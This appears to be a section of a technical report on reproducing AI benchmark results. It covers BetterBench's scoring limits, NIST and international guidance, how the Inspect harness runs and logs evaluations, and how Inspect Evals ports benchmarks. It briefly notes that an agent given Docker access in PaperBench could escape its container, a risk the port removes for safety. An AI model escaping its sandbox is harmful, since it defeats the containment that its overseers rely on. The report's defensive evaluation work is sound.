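Each of the 32 criteria in the usability score has the same weight, so a replication script counts as much as code comments or a licence and can raise the score by at most 0.47 points. Nineteen of the criteria concern documentation.

A benchmark with no replication script and no error bars can still score almost as high on usability as GPQA, which scores 11.0. Suppose a benchmark has public code and data but earns no other points for implementation, and gets full marks for maintenance and for everything in documentation except uncertainty. Its usability score would be 345/32, or 10.8.

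Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights and coarse grades are limitations. A script that reproduces one result out of 20 earns the same 10 points as a script that reproduces 19. They kept the number of grades small to make grading more objective. That is a reasonable tradeoff, but they don't report how often two reviewers disagreed before agreeing on a score, so readers can't judge how well it worked.

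Developers can also raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria. The developers of the invented legal benchmark could add a canary string, rules for use and a build status. Their implementation score would rise from 6.5 to 10.5, even though the script still covered only two of the five results. Deleting the script would then lower the score by only one point.

Reuel and colleagues reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. This is a good answer if developers use the criteria as a to-do list, but it is less convincing if someone uses the scores to choose between benchmarks, which is one of the uses they propose. They also suggest that regulators could require a minimum score before accepting a benchmark as proof of compliance, which would give developers a strong reason to game the score. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with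 their warning that the assessment gives only minimum assurance and can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular purpose.

The team also filled in the checklist for BetterBench itself, treating it as a benchmark of benchmarks. It answered "yes" to having a build status, though it had not yet released the code. It answered "not applicable" for the replication script, explaining that the code would follow on publication. If the checklist's own writers count code they have only promised, other developers probably will too, so someone else should check the answers.

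### Validity

A benchmark can meet all 46 criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Reviewers check whether developers explain how the tasks relate to the ability being tested, but not whether the explanation is right. Reuel and colleagues say that judging this would need experts in each subject and was beyond the scope of their work.

The BetterBench criteria can miss flaws like the one in τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that did nothing passed some of the tasks. The closest criterion covers random performance, but an agent that takes random actions might well have failed those tasks. The criterion on automatic scoring might have helped if the developers had tested the scorer on empty replies, but it does not specify what validation must include.

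*Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, concentrates on validity. Its eight recommendations overlap with the BetterBench criteria on contamination, statistics and defining the ability being tested. It also recommends that developers ensure the test measures only the intended ability, analyse models' errors, and explicitly justify the benchmark's validity.

### Whether a high score predicts reproducible results

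Reuel and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks with higher BetterBench scores give more reproducible results. They found a correlation of 0.69 between design and usability scores, but both scores come from the same reviewers reading the same material. At most, the correlation suggests that developers who take care over one part of a benchmark tend to take care over the rest. To test whether higher scores predict reproducibility, independent teams would have to rerun published evaluations on high-scoring and low-scoring benchmarks and compare how much the new results differ from the published ones.

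The history of MMLU doesn't really fit the prediction. MMLU has the lowest score of the 24, and LLaMA-65B's results on it varied widely between programs. But its original code was public, and the results differed because other teams wrote their own versions for their harnesses. GPQA's BetterBench score is twice as high, yet harnesses also differ in how they score models on it. Since reviewers look only at what the benchmark's own developers released, a high score can't show that a popular harness implements the benchmark faithfully.

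Meeting some of the criteria would probably improve reproducibility, even if the total score does not predict it. For example, a complete replication script and a list of exact library versions each prevent a known kind of failure. Someone choosing a benchmark to reproduce would therefore learn more from the grades on those criteria than from the total.

### The repository and the checklist since 2024

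Reuel and colleagues promised to keep adding benchmarks to the public BetterBench database. It gives each benchmark's design and usability scores and a rating of up to three stars, and explains every grade. Anyone can suggest a benchmark, and people who disagree with a grade can request a re-assessment. In September 2026, the website's front page still gave the number of assessed benchmarks as 24.

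The grades need regular updates even if the list does not grow. The maintenance criteria cover the past year and the past three months, so a grade from 2024 no longer shows whether the code still works or whether anyone still answers questions.

Developers must submit a completed checklist to get their benchmark into the database, so the number of submissions would be a rough measure of how many developers use the checklist. The website's front page does not give that number. Submissions would show only that developers had filled in the checklist. Finding out whether it improves benchmarks would require comparing drafts from before and after its use.

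### Later guidance

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025, covers problems specific to agents. Developers use it to check whether an agent can pass a task without completing it, or complete it without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Someone has to examine the tasks and try to fool the scorer, whereas a BetterBench reviewer can work mostly from documents. Zhu and colleagues come from universities, companies and the UK institute that develops Inspect, but the checklist is a research proposal with no official force.

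In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a November 2026 guide on Hugging Face's site, Ghosh (2026) argued for open development. If developers share tasks, environments and tools, others can start from those and spend their effort on subject knowledge and on checking that the results support the claims. Private methods, code and data make this checking harder.

Official guidance has focused on people who run benchmarks. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices called AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft fills a gap in BetterBench, since even a well-made benchmark gives misleading results if evaluators choose it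 for the wrong purpose or run it badly.

The draft focuses on what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough.

NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. Official guidance from July still linked to the draft. NIST's news list from early December doesn't include a final version either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft.

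A companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, followed in February. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that can account for differences between benchmark items as well as between the language models being compared. It illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The report explains how to calculate uncertainty, which BetterBench only rewards developers for reporting.

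In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives. The comment period ended on 6 October (NIST, 2026).

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the guidance that still linked to the January draft. The network includes nine countries and the European Union, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the network's first completed guidance on best practice. It is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and does not cover building them. For agent evaluations, it refers readers to other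 work, including the NIST draft and the paper by Zhu and colleagues.

Much of the network's advice concerns checks for evaluators to make before trusting a benchmark. They should read some of the items, find out whether the leading models already score near the maximum, and calculate whether there are enough items to detect the differences they care about. If software or a language model does the scoring, they should compare its scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

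The network also advises evaluators to always score every model's outputs in the same way, but allows them to use different prompts for different models when they want to measure the most each model can do. BetterBench has no equivalent rule because it grades the benchmark, not how people use it.

Evaluators have another reason to follow such advice because, according to the network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity. Meeting that requirement could be expensive for small evaluators, and the network does not settle whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

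## How Inspect runs and records an evaluation

Inspect is a general-purpose harness. Evaluators write a short Python program that specifies the items, how the model should attempt them and how to score the results. Inspect then calls the model, enforces any limits and writes a log. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. JJ Allaire, the founder of Meridian Labs, created Inspect.

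### Release and adoption

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect under an open-source licence on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes the aim as a consistent approach to safety evaluations around the world. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, argued that organisations could not collaborate on testing without a shared way of doing it, and hoped that other safety institutes and universities would build on the software.

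Some organisations now depend on Inspect. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its work and says METR has built its own cloud platform on it. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, retired its in-house framework after a three-month trial and builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. The institute also counts more than 240 contributors to the code and says other governments use Inspect, but doesn't name them.

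The UK AI Security Institute picked these examples to promote its own software. They show that serious evaluators rely on Inspect, but they don't show what share of published scores comes from it. Other toolmakers also support it. For example, Docent, which Kapoor and colleagues used to search rollouts, can import Inspect log files.

### A benchmark of two questions

An Inspect evaluation has three parts. The dataset holds the items, which Inspect calls samples. The solver produces an answer to each item and can be anything from a single model call to a complete agent. The scorer grades the answer. This program defines a benchmark with two questions, one of them the MMLU question about daps and baps:

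```python
from inspect_ai.solver import multiple_choice
from inspect_ai.scorer import choice
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai import Task, task

questions = [
    Sample(
        id="daps",
        input="Four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal "
              "three baps. How many daps equal 42 baps?",
        choices=["28", "21", "40", "30"],
        target="C",
    ),
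    Sample(
        id="train",
        input="A train covers 90 km in 45 minutes. "
              "What is its average speed in km/h?",
        choices=["120", "90", "135", "60"],
        target="A",
    ),
]

@task
def arithmetic():
    return Task(
        dataset=questions,
        solver=multiple_choice(),
        scorer=choice(),
        epochs=4,
    )
```

The command `inspect eval arithmetic.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna` runs the evaluation. The function `multiple_choice()` puts each question and its options into a standard prompt and sends it to the model through OpenAI's API. The model writes a reply, and `choice()` compares the letter in the reply with the target, so this is generation scoring. The setting `epochs=4` makes Inspect run each question four times.

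Suppose the model answers the first question correctly three times out of four and the second question every time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect first combines the repeats of each question, by default with an average, and then combines the results across questions. The two averages are 0.75 and 1, so the accuracy is 87.5%. Most built-in scorers also report a standard error. Inspect calculates it from the question averages, so it doesn't treat each repeat as an independent question.

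Evaluators can combine repeats in other ways and report several results from one run. With `epochs=Epochs(4, ["mean", "pass_at_4"])`, the example would score 87.5% on `mean` and 100% on `pass_at_4`, because the model got each question right at least once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* explains how to declare in the code which result is the headline figure. The log stores this declaration, which makes it harder to switch to the more favorable one without anyone noticing.

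Seeds control the order of items and answer options. In the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial, the setting `shuffle_choices=42` shuffles the options of each HellaSwag question the same way in every run, and Inspect updates the correct letter to match. This seed doesn't affect how the model picks its tokens, so the replies can still differ between runs.

### Turning it into an agent task

The next program hides the exchange rates in a file and gives the model tools to find them:

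```python
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.agent import react
from inspect_ai.tool import bash, python
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@task
def market():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            id="ledger",
            input="The file trades.csv records swaps of daps, "
                  "yaps and baps. Submit the number of daps "
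                  "that 42 baps are worth.",
            files={"trades.csv": "trades.csv"},
            target="40",
        )],
        solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()], attempts=1),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
        time_limit=900,
    )
```

Inspect starts a Docker container and copies the file into it. The built-in agent `react()` then lets the model run commands inside the container until the model submits an answer or the attempt reaches 30 messages or 15 minutes. If the attempt reaches either limit, Inspect still scores whatever the agent has produced.

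Small choices in this code can change the score a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's own example sets `attempts=3`, which gives the agent up to two more tries if its first submission is wrong. An agent with a 50% chance on each try would then score 87.5%, even if it learned nothing from the rejections. The `includes()` scorer also accepts any submission that contains the target, so an agent that wrongly submits "140" passes. Rerunning the evaluation in Inspect would repeat this error.

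Evaluators can also replace `react()` with an outside agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent runs in the container, and a component called the agent bridge passes its model requests through Inspect, which logs them and counts the tokens. Inspect can track less of what such an agent does between requests. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* warns that working time, which excludes waiting, can miss commands that the agent runs on its own.

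The bridge can also change how an agent behaves. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog*, Inspect 0.3.278 (9 October 2026) and later releases run Claude Code's web searches with the version of the search tool it requests, unless the evaluators choose another. Earlier releases could substitute a different version. Inspect 0.3.283 (21 October) began recording an outside agent's calls to tools that run outside the container. Evaluators comparing logs from before and after these dates should check which release produced each log.

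### What the log stores

Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, including ones that fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* lists the log's fields, which cover the generation settings, the solver and scorer with their arguments, the limits, and the versions of software packages. For each attempt, the log records the input, the messages, the tool calls, the output, the scores, the token counts, the start and end times, and any error or limit that ended the attempt.

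Model names in Inspect start with the provider, as in `openai/gpt-6-luna`, so the log also shows who served the model. Most of the results that Batzner and colleagues collected lack this information. The log also stores the text of each item, so evaluators can match items by content. This would have helped when Batzner and colleagues reran HELM and the same ID numbers pointed to different questions. However, the log has no checksum for the whole dataset, so evaluators will notice a change only if they compare the items.

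If the code is in a Git repository, which keeps each version that developers commit, the log records which commit was used and whether the code had uncommitted changes. A reader can later retrieve the committed version but may not be able to recover the uncommitted changes, because the log records only that they existed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* describes a quick way to repeat a run. `inspect log export-config` extracts the settings from a log, including the model, the solver and the generation settings, and `inspect eval --run-config` starts a new run with them. The description doesn't mention package versions, so repeating a run carefully also requires installing the versions listed in the log.

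Inspect keeps the full text of only the first few API requests and responses for each model, plus any that fail, unless the evaluators ask for all of them. This saves space, and the messages themselves remain in the log. But if the way Inspect translates messages for the provider changed partway through a long run, the log might not show it.

When an evaluator corrects a score in the log, Inspect keeps the old value and records the editor's name and reason. It also records changes to the settings during a run, such as a longer time limit. These records guard against confusion more than dishonesty because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, whoever wrote a log controls every field in it.

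### Rescoring a saved log

Correcting the faulty scorer in the agent example doesn't require a new run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command, `inspect score`, that applies a scorer to an existing log. By default it writes a new file and keeps the old scores next to the new ones. The evaluators could replace `includes()` with a scorer that requires the exact number and count how many passes become failures, without paying for another model call. Rescoring the $10,400 test from the worked bill would cost only as much as the grading.

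Rescoring works less well when the scorer has to inspect the agent's container, as it does on SWE-bench, because the container is usually gone by then. Evaluators need to save the patch or other files that the scorer uses.

Checking other people's results this way also carries a security risk. The UK AI Security Institute warns that rescoring or retrying a log runs code named in it, and advises doing this only with logs from trusted sources. Before version 0.3.286 (28 October 2026), even editing a score or recalculating the average could load such code. Anyone checking a stranger's score should use an isolated machine.

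### Crashes, retries and unreadable answers

Agent A solved six tasks out of ten and crashed on two, so its score could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how the crashed runs were treated. Inspect supports each of these methods, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* describes the settings.

| Setting | What happens to the two crashes | Agent A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The first one stops the evaluation | None |
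| `fail_on_error=0.2` | Inspect tolerates them and leaves them unscored | 6/8 = 75% |
| `fail_on_error=False` and `score_on_error=True` | Inspect scores what the agent left behind | 60% if it left no answer |
| `retry_on_error=1`, with both retries finishing | Inspect runs each task once more | 60% to 80% |

The default is the safest choice for a published score because it forces the evaluators to deal with the crash, but it is impractical in a test with thousands of attempts. Whichever setting they choose, the log records it along with the numbers of scored and unscored items, so a reader with the log can recalculate the score under another rule.

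Retrying after a crash can raise scores. Suppose an agent solves a task in 50% of attempts, fails in 30% and crashes in 20% because of a bug in the agent. It scores 50% if crashes count as failures. Allowing one retry raises this to 60%, and allowing ten raises it to almost 62.5%, while a task on which the agent never crashes is never retried. The UK AI Security Institute describes this risk and recommends comparing retried items with the others. That comparison can mislead, since items that cause crashes may also be harder. A better check is to count every retried item as a failure and see how far the score falls, which is possible because Inspect saves the errors that led to retries.

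Eval sets, which run many evaluations together, retry failed ones up to ten times by default. Once a retry succeeds, Inspect deletes the logs of the failed runs unless evaluators turn this off. Evaluators who intend to publish should keep those logs, because they may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

Harnesses also differ in how they treat replies with no readable answer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect counts a reply in the wrong format as incorrect and an empty reply as "no answer". Both score zero and stay in the denominator. By default, Inspect averages repeats before computing the final figures, which turns "no answer" into a plain zero. To report unreadable answers separately, evaluators have to count them from the individual scores.

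### Features that reduce the cost

Inspect can store a model's replies and reuse them instead of sending an identical request again. Reusing a stored reply costs nothing, whereas a provider's prompt caching only makes part of the input cheaper. According to the UK AI Security Institute's caching guide, requests must match in their generation settings, tools and repeat number, among other things, so four repeats still produce four separate replies. Stored replies expire after a week by default.

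Caching is useful while someone is fixing a scorer or a chart, but a rerun that uses cached replies can't test reproducibility. If an evaluator reruns the two-question benchmark the next day with the cache on, the score will match because Inspect reuses the first day's replies.

Inspect runs model calls in parallel, which saves time but not tokens. It adjusts the number of simultaneous requests to what the provider allows, and it can split an evaluation among several machines and merge the logs. Shorter runs also help repeatability with hosted models, because a provider is less likely to change a model during a two-hour run than during a two-week one.

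Resuming an interrupted run can save much more. If the $10,400 test stops after 3,000 of its 4,000 attempts, starting over would waste $7,800. The UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Sets* explains that if evaluators rerun the same command, Inspect will reuse the completed attempts and run the rest. They can also add a model or more repeats later. After a crash, evaluators can often recover finished attempts that Inspect had not yet written to the log, if they do so within three days.

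To reuse an attempt, Inspect has to match it with the right item. If the items have no fixed identifiers, Inspect numbers them in order, so shuffling them changes which number each item gets. Inspect detects its own shuffling and won't reuse the attempts, but it can't detect shuffling by other code. Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving every item an explicit identifier, as both example programs do. A set resumed weeks later can also mix answers from two versions of a hosted model, although the timestamps in the log will show the gap.

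Evaluators can limit each attempt by messages, model calls, tokens, time or cost. An agent with a 15-minute time limit has only five minutes to work if it spends ten waiting for a busy provider to accept its requests. A limit on working time excludes this waiting, so the agent's score depends less on the time of day. The UK AI Security Institute recommends setting an ordinary time limit as well, because working time can be undercounted.

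To set a cost limit, evaluators supply separate prices for fresh input, output, writing to the provider's cache and reading from it, so that cached tokens aren't charged at the full rate. A limit of $5 per attempt would cap the 4,000-attempt test at about $20,000. An attempt can go slightly over its limit because the exact cost of a model call is known only when the call ends.

Limits also affect what an evaluation measures. The UK AI Security Institute found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A team that lowers the limit to save money is running a different configuration and should expect a different score.

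### What Inspect fixes, records and leaves to the user

In this table, "Fixes" means that Inspect can hold something constant between runs. "Records" means that Inspect saves the information, but the evaluators make the choice.

| Source of divergence | Inspect's role | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Order of items and options | Fixes | Only if the evaluators set a seed |
| Combining repeats | Fixes | Averages each item's repeats unless told otherwise |
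| Limits on an attempt | Fixes | Also records which limit ended it |
| Items | Records | Text of each item, but no checksum for the dataset |
| Prompt wording | Records | Messages that the model received |
| Decoding settings | Records | Values that the evaluators set; provider defaults may not appear |
| Scorer | Records | Name and arguments, with the score for each attempt |
| Crashed attempts | Records | Errors, retries and the rule in force |
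| Software versions | Records | Someone still has to reinstall them |
| Container | Records | Type and configuration file; the evaluators must fix the versions inside |
| Hosted model | Records | Name and request numbers, but not a silent change |
| Serving hardware and batching | Leaves to the user | Mostly under the provider's control |
| Live websites | Leaves to the user | Saved tool results show what the agent saw |

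Most of the entries are marked "records", so Inspect is more useful for explaining why two scores differ than for preventing the difference. That is still a large improvement over a results table with only a model's name and score. But the benefit depends on publishing the log, and evaluators may have good reasons to keep it private, such as the risk that test questions will end up in training data.

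Prompt wording is hard to standardise because no wording is correct for every purpose. Inspect's `multiple_choice()` has a standard prompt, so two Inspect users are likely to ask a question in the same way. Their scores still don't necessarily match those from another harness, and on TruthfulQA, Inspect and lm-eval differ by more than 20 points. The UK AI Security Institute found that it needed agreed practices as well as shared software. It describes methods for getting the best performance out of a model as "often inconsistent", and its science team spent two months standardising how the institute's researchers run such experiments.

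Inspect's default for grading by a model can undermine comparisons between models. In the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluators name another model. Two models tested this way have different graders, and the model that grades more leniently gains an advantage. The option `--model-role grader=`, followed by a model name, gives both the same grader. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* also lets evaluators use several graders and take the majority grade. The log records which model graded the answers, and evaluators who notice the problem late can rescore the saved answers.

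Inspect can do little about changes in hosted models. An older version of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation notes that a name such as `gpt-4` can refer to different versions over time and recommends dated names. Since version 0.3.277 (6 October 2026), Inspect has recorded providers' request IDs even when it leaves the full requests out of the log. An evaluator can use these IDs to ask a provider about a particular reply, but only the provider can look them up, so they are of little use to outsiders unless it is willing to answer.

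### The Engineering Playbook

The UK AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026 to explain the systems it has built around Inspect. It argues that every team attempting serious evaluations has to develop such systems, usually from scratch and without documenting them. The guide has five parts, and Inspect is the core of the first, Evaluate.

The Isolate part covers how to contain untrusted code, with stronger barriers for riskier tests. The Connect part describes a layer between researchers and model providers that lets an organisation audit model calls and control spending. This supplements Inspect's cost limits, which apply to one attempt at a time and can't stop a team from starting too many runs. The Run part covers the computers and data that researchers use every day.

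Scale explains how to host the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. It is the most useful of the five parts for reproducibility, because a team that runs its own copy of a model controls the weights and the serving software. But few teams have a supercomputer, and the guide doesn't apply to models that companies keep private.

The Playbook links to open-source code only where it exists, so readers will have to build some of the systems themselves. The institute suggests that an organisation could use all five parts as a plan for its own evaluation platform, or adopt just the ones it needs. Other organisations already use individual parts, including Inspect and the institute's tools for isolating code, but the institute has not published evidence that anyone has adopted the whole plan. The institute calls the Playbook a snapshot that it will keep updating.

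### Relying on one framework

A shared framework saves a lot of repeated work. Apollo Research said that Inspect had features that would have taken its own team months to build. Teams that use Inspect can also exchange programs and read each other's logs. Other projects can build on Inspect, such as Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made benchmarks, and the converters that turn logs into a shared schema.

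A bug in a shared framework affects everyone who uses it, and agreement between two teams is then no protection. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog for October 2026 lists several fixes that bear directly on scores:

- When Inspect ran local models through Hugging Face's software, simultaneous requests for different models or settings could all use the model and settings of the first request (fixed on 6 October).
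- Two text-matching scorers, `exact()` and `f1()`, gave full marks when their clean-up step left nothing of the correct answer (fixed on 6 October).
- The logged inputs and outputs of a model could change if an agent later edited a message (fixed on 25 October).
- A blank answer option could shift the letters of the options in a multiple-choice question (fixed on 31 October).

The first of these could have invalidated a comparison between two local models, and the third affects the record people would use to find such errors. The changelog includes no estimate of how many published results these errors affected. Most of the errors occur only under unusual conditions, so the number may be small.

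These entries are also a reason to favour Inspect. Private harnesses have bugs too, as Li and colleagues found when they audited their own code, and few teams look as carefully or publish what they find. A widely used open project has more people to notice faults and one place to report them. The log also records which version of Inspect was used, which helps users work out whether a fault affected their results.

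Frequent releases create a different problem. The institute released 11 versions between 6 and 31 October, and four of them list breaking changes, which can stop existing programs from working. Other releases can change results without causing an error. Version 0.3.277 began to treat `shuffle=0` as a request to shuffle with seed 0, so an evaluator who uses this setting and tests only the first 50 items of a benchmark could now get a different 50. Version 0.3.278 changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that scores may shift. Later that month, two releases changed how Inspect calculates working time, so the same limit could end an attempt at a different point.

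Evaluators can avoid surprises by using one version of Inspect for a whole project, but an older version may not run new models properly. Inspect added support for Gemini 4 Argon on 14 October and for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 25 October. Teams that stay on an old version also miss security fixes, which matter when an agent runs untrusted code. If they have to upgrade, they can rerun an earlier model on the new version to see whether its score has changed.

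Dependence on the institute seems a smaller risk. A future government could cut its budget or give it other priorities, but the licence lets anyone continue developing the code, and Meridian Labs and many outside contributors already know it well. The institute's influence over default settings is harder to avoid. Many users will never change the standard prompt, the rule for unreadable answers or the choice of grader, so a poor default can affect many published scores.

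Two teams that both use Inspect can agree on a wrong score because of a shared bug or a poor default. Evaluators can guard against this by running a few hundred items in a second harness with the same prompt and scoring method. This takes some work, because harnesses usually implement the same benchmark differently, but it is worth doing when a decision depends on the result.

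## Keeping shared benchmark code correct

A framework such as Inspect can run almost any benchmark, but someone first has to port the benchmark, which means rewriting it in the form the framework needs. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that when organisations did this separately, they duplicated each other's work, nobody outside reviewed their code, and they ran fewer evaluations than they wanted to. In 2024 the UK institute, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute in Toronto launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of ported benchmarks. Sharing a ported benchmark saves work, but any mistake in it affects everyone who uses it.

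### From paper to port

Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* describes how to port a benchmark. The contributor starts with the paper and the original code, if there is any, and works out which part of the dataset to use, what the prompts look like and how the original scores replies. Papers often leave some of this open, so the contributor logs each decision, the reason for it and its likely effect on scores. The contributor also works out what a model would score by guessing or returning empty answers. This check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks.

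The contributor then pins the dataset by requesting a specific version of it. Without pinning, the program downloads whatever version is current, and the questions can change between runs. The UK AI Security Institute recommends pinning by commit hash, a long code that identifies one saved version of the files. Pinned files can still become unavailable. Zhao and colleagues describe a legal dataset that lm-eval could no longer load after a change on Hugging Face's site, although nobody had changed lm-eval's code.

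The prompts and the scorer have to match the original too. The contributor can run five to ten items on a cheap model and compare the actual prompts and replies with the paper's description. To test the scorer, the contributor can write a gold solver, a small program that submits the known correct answers without calling the model under test. It should get full marks. The contributor also checks the scorer against a few replies scored by hand or with another implementation, including ties, invalid answers and partly correct answers. Finally, the contributor runs some models and compares their scores with published ones.

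### Checks in the first eight months

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, which by then held more than 70 evaluations. Volunteers did much of the porting in groups of five to ten engineers, and each group worked for five weeks under one project manager. The manager and another volunteer reviewed a written plan before any coding began, and volunteers tested each other's ports in pairs. Automated tests covered the basic functions. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a leading model or a human could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can lower every model's score without causing an error.

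Contributors then ran leading models and investigated any score that differed from the reference result by more than 5%. Differences this large were fairly common, and Abbas and colleagues attribute them to papers that omit settings such as temperature. Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset when they could, but to save money they often ran a random 10–20% of it, or as much as $100 would buy.

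A small subset makes this a weak test. Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the contributor runs 100 of them. The standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so a perfect port would fall outside a 5-point margin about a quarter of the time. A port that shifts every score by 5 points would pass about half the time. If the original code still works, a better test is to run the same items through both versions and compare each result.

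A later procedure set an even smaller budget. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI coding agents, specifies a report on three models, each run on the full dataset or on as many items as $5 of computing covers, whichever is cheaper. The minimum is 20 items, which gives a standard error of about 10 points for a model that scores 70%. A report of that size can reveal a scorer that rejects every answer but is too small to reveal a 5-point error.

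Agent benchmarks are harder to check because they have few tasks and a model may solve none of them. If a model scores zero on the port and the published score is also zero, the match is little evidence that the port works. Abbas and colleagues therefore required contributors to read the logs for failures with an obvious fix. The maintainers also struggled to get results on private test sets, because each owner restricts access in its own way.

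### Choosing the number of repeats

To decide how many repeats a benchmark needs, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random items ten times each. They then apply Miller's rule and look for a number of repeats, K, that makes the variance between repeats divided by K much smaller than the variance between items.

The method doesn't define "much smaller". In Miller's example of chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, four repeats reduce the first variance to half the second, and 20 reduce it to a tenth. The trial run also needs 1,000 attempts, which is cheap for short questions but would cost $2,600 for the agent task in the worked bill. The rule is designed for a single model's score, so it undervalues repeats for comparing two similar models.

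### Version numbers for benchmarks

Ports keep changing after release as maintainers fix bugs and datasets disappear. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives every benchmark a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Contributors raise the number when a change could affect scores, such as a new prompt, a dataset update or a correction to the scorer, so scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be comparable. They change the letter when an update could break the commands people use to run the benchmark. Old scores remain comparable if only the letter changes.

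Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows this with MLE-bench, a set of data-science contests. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, skips a contest that is no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each item to six minutes. If an evaluator tests GPT-4o under 3-A and GPT-5 under 4-B, some of GPT-5's advantage could come from the extra time. The evaluator can rerun GPT-4o under 4-B or install 3-A to test GPT-5. Rerunning is expensive when there are many old models, and it is impossible for hosted models that the provider has withdrawn.

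Results from two logs with the same benchmark version number may not be comparable, because the number covers only the benchmark's code. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* therefore goes too far in saying that matching version numbers make results comparable. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the 23 November release, shows that it works with Inspect 0.3.285 or any later version. Two people can therefore run the same benchmark version on different versions of Inspect, and some Inspect updates change prompts or time limits. The logs list both packages, so anyone comparing scores should check both.

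### Departures from PaperBench

Some ports differ from the original on purpose. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* lists how its unfinished port of OpenAI's paper-reproduction benchmark departs from OpenAI's version.

| Feature | OpenAI's version | Inspect Evals port |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Agents can build and run containers | Not available |
| Agent program | Custom loop | Inspect's `react()` |
| File tools | Read part of a file, search a file | Text editor |
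| Long conversations | Drops messages but keeps 70% | Inspect's automatic truncation |
| Reminders about time | Every five steps | None |
| Time lost to retries | Subtracted | Not subtracted by the port's time limit |
| Particular models | Special handling for some OpenAI and Anthropic models | None |

The maintainers dropped Docker for safety. OpenAI's version gives an agent access to the host machine's Docker software so that it can test its work in a fresh container, but the agent could use that access to escape its own container. Most of the other changes make the port simpler to maintain.

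These changes probably affect scores. An agent that gets no reminders may run out of time before it writes the script that the grader needs. Inspect Evals doesn't report scores from both versions, so the size of the effect is unknown. By default, the port also runs 23 papers instead of the 20 in the published results, and it uses a grader meant for testing that gives every submission zero. A score from this port measures a model with a different scaffold, so it isn't interchangeable with OpenAI's figures.

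### From one package to a register

By May 2026, Inspect Evals had grown to more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 Inspect tasks. In *About the Register*, its maintainers explain why they could no longer keep everything in one package. Benchmarks need different versions of the same software libraries, so an update for one could break another, and thorough review slowed down every contribution.

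Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has not accepted code for new benchmarks. Contributors keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals pins each entry to a full commit hash, and users install each benchmark separately. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public, the commit exists and the name is not a duplicate. Anthropic's Claude then reviews whether the task looks runnable, whether the description matches the code and whether the code contains anything dangerous.

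This makes old versions easier to rerun, but a listing is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance into the old package was. The guidelines on validity and scoring are no longer mandatory, and Claude's review doesn't compare scores with the original paper. The maintainers plan to show which standards each benchmark meets and leave the choice to users.

They have also restricted changes to the existing ports. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomes bug fixes from the community, but the November package page limits code changes to pre-approved contributors. Anyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it.

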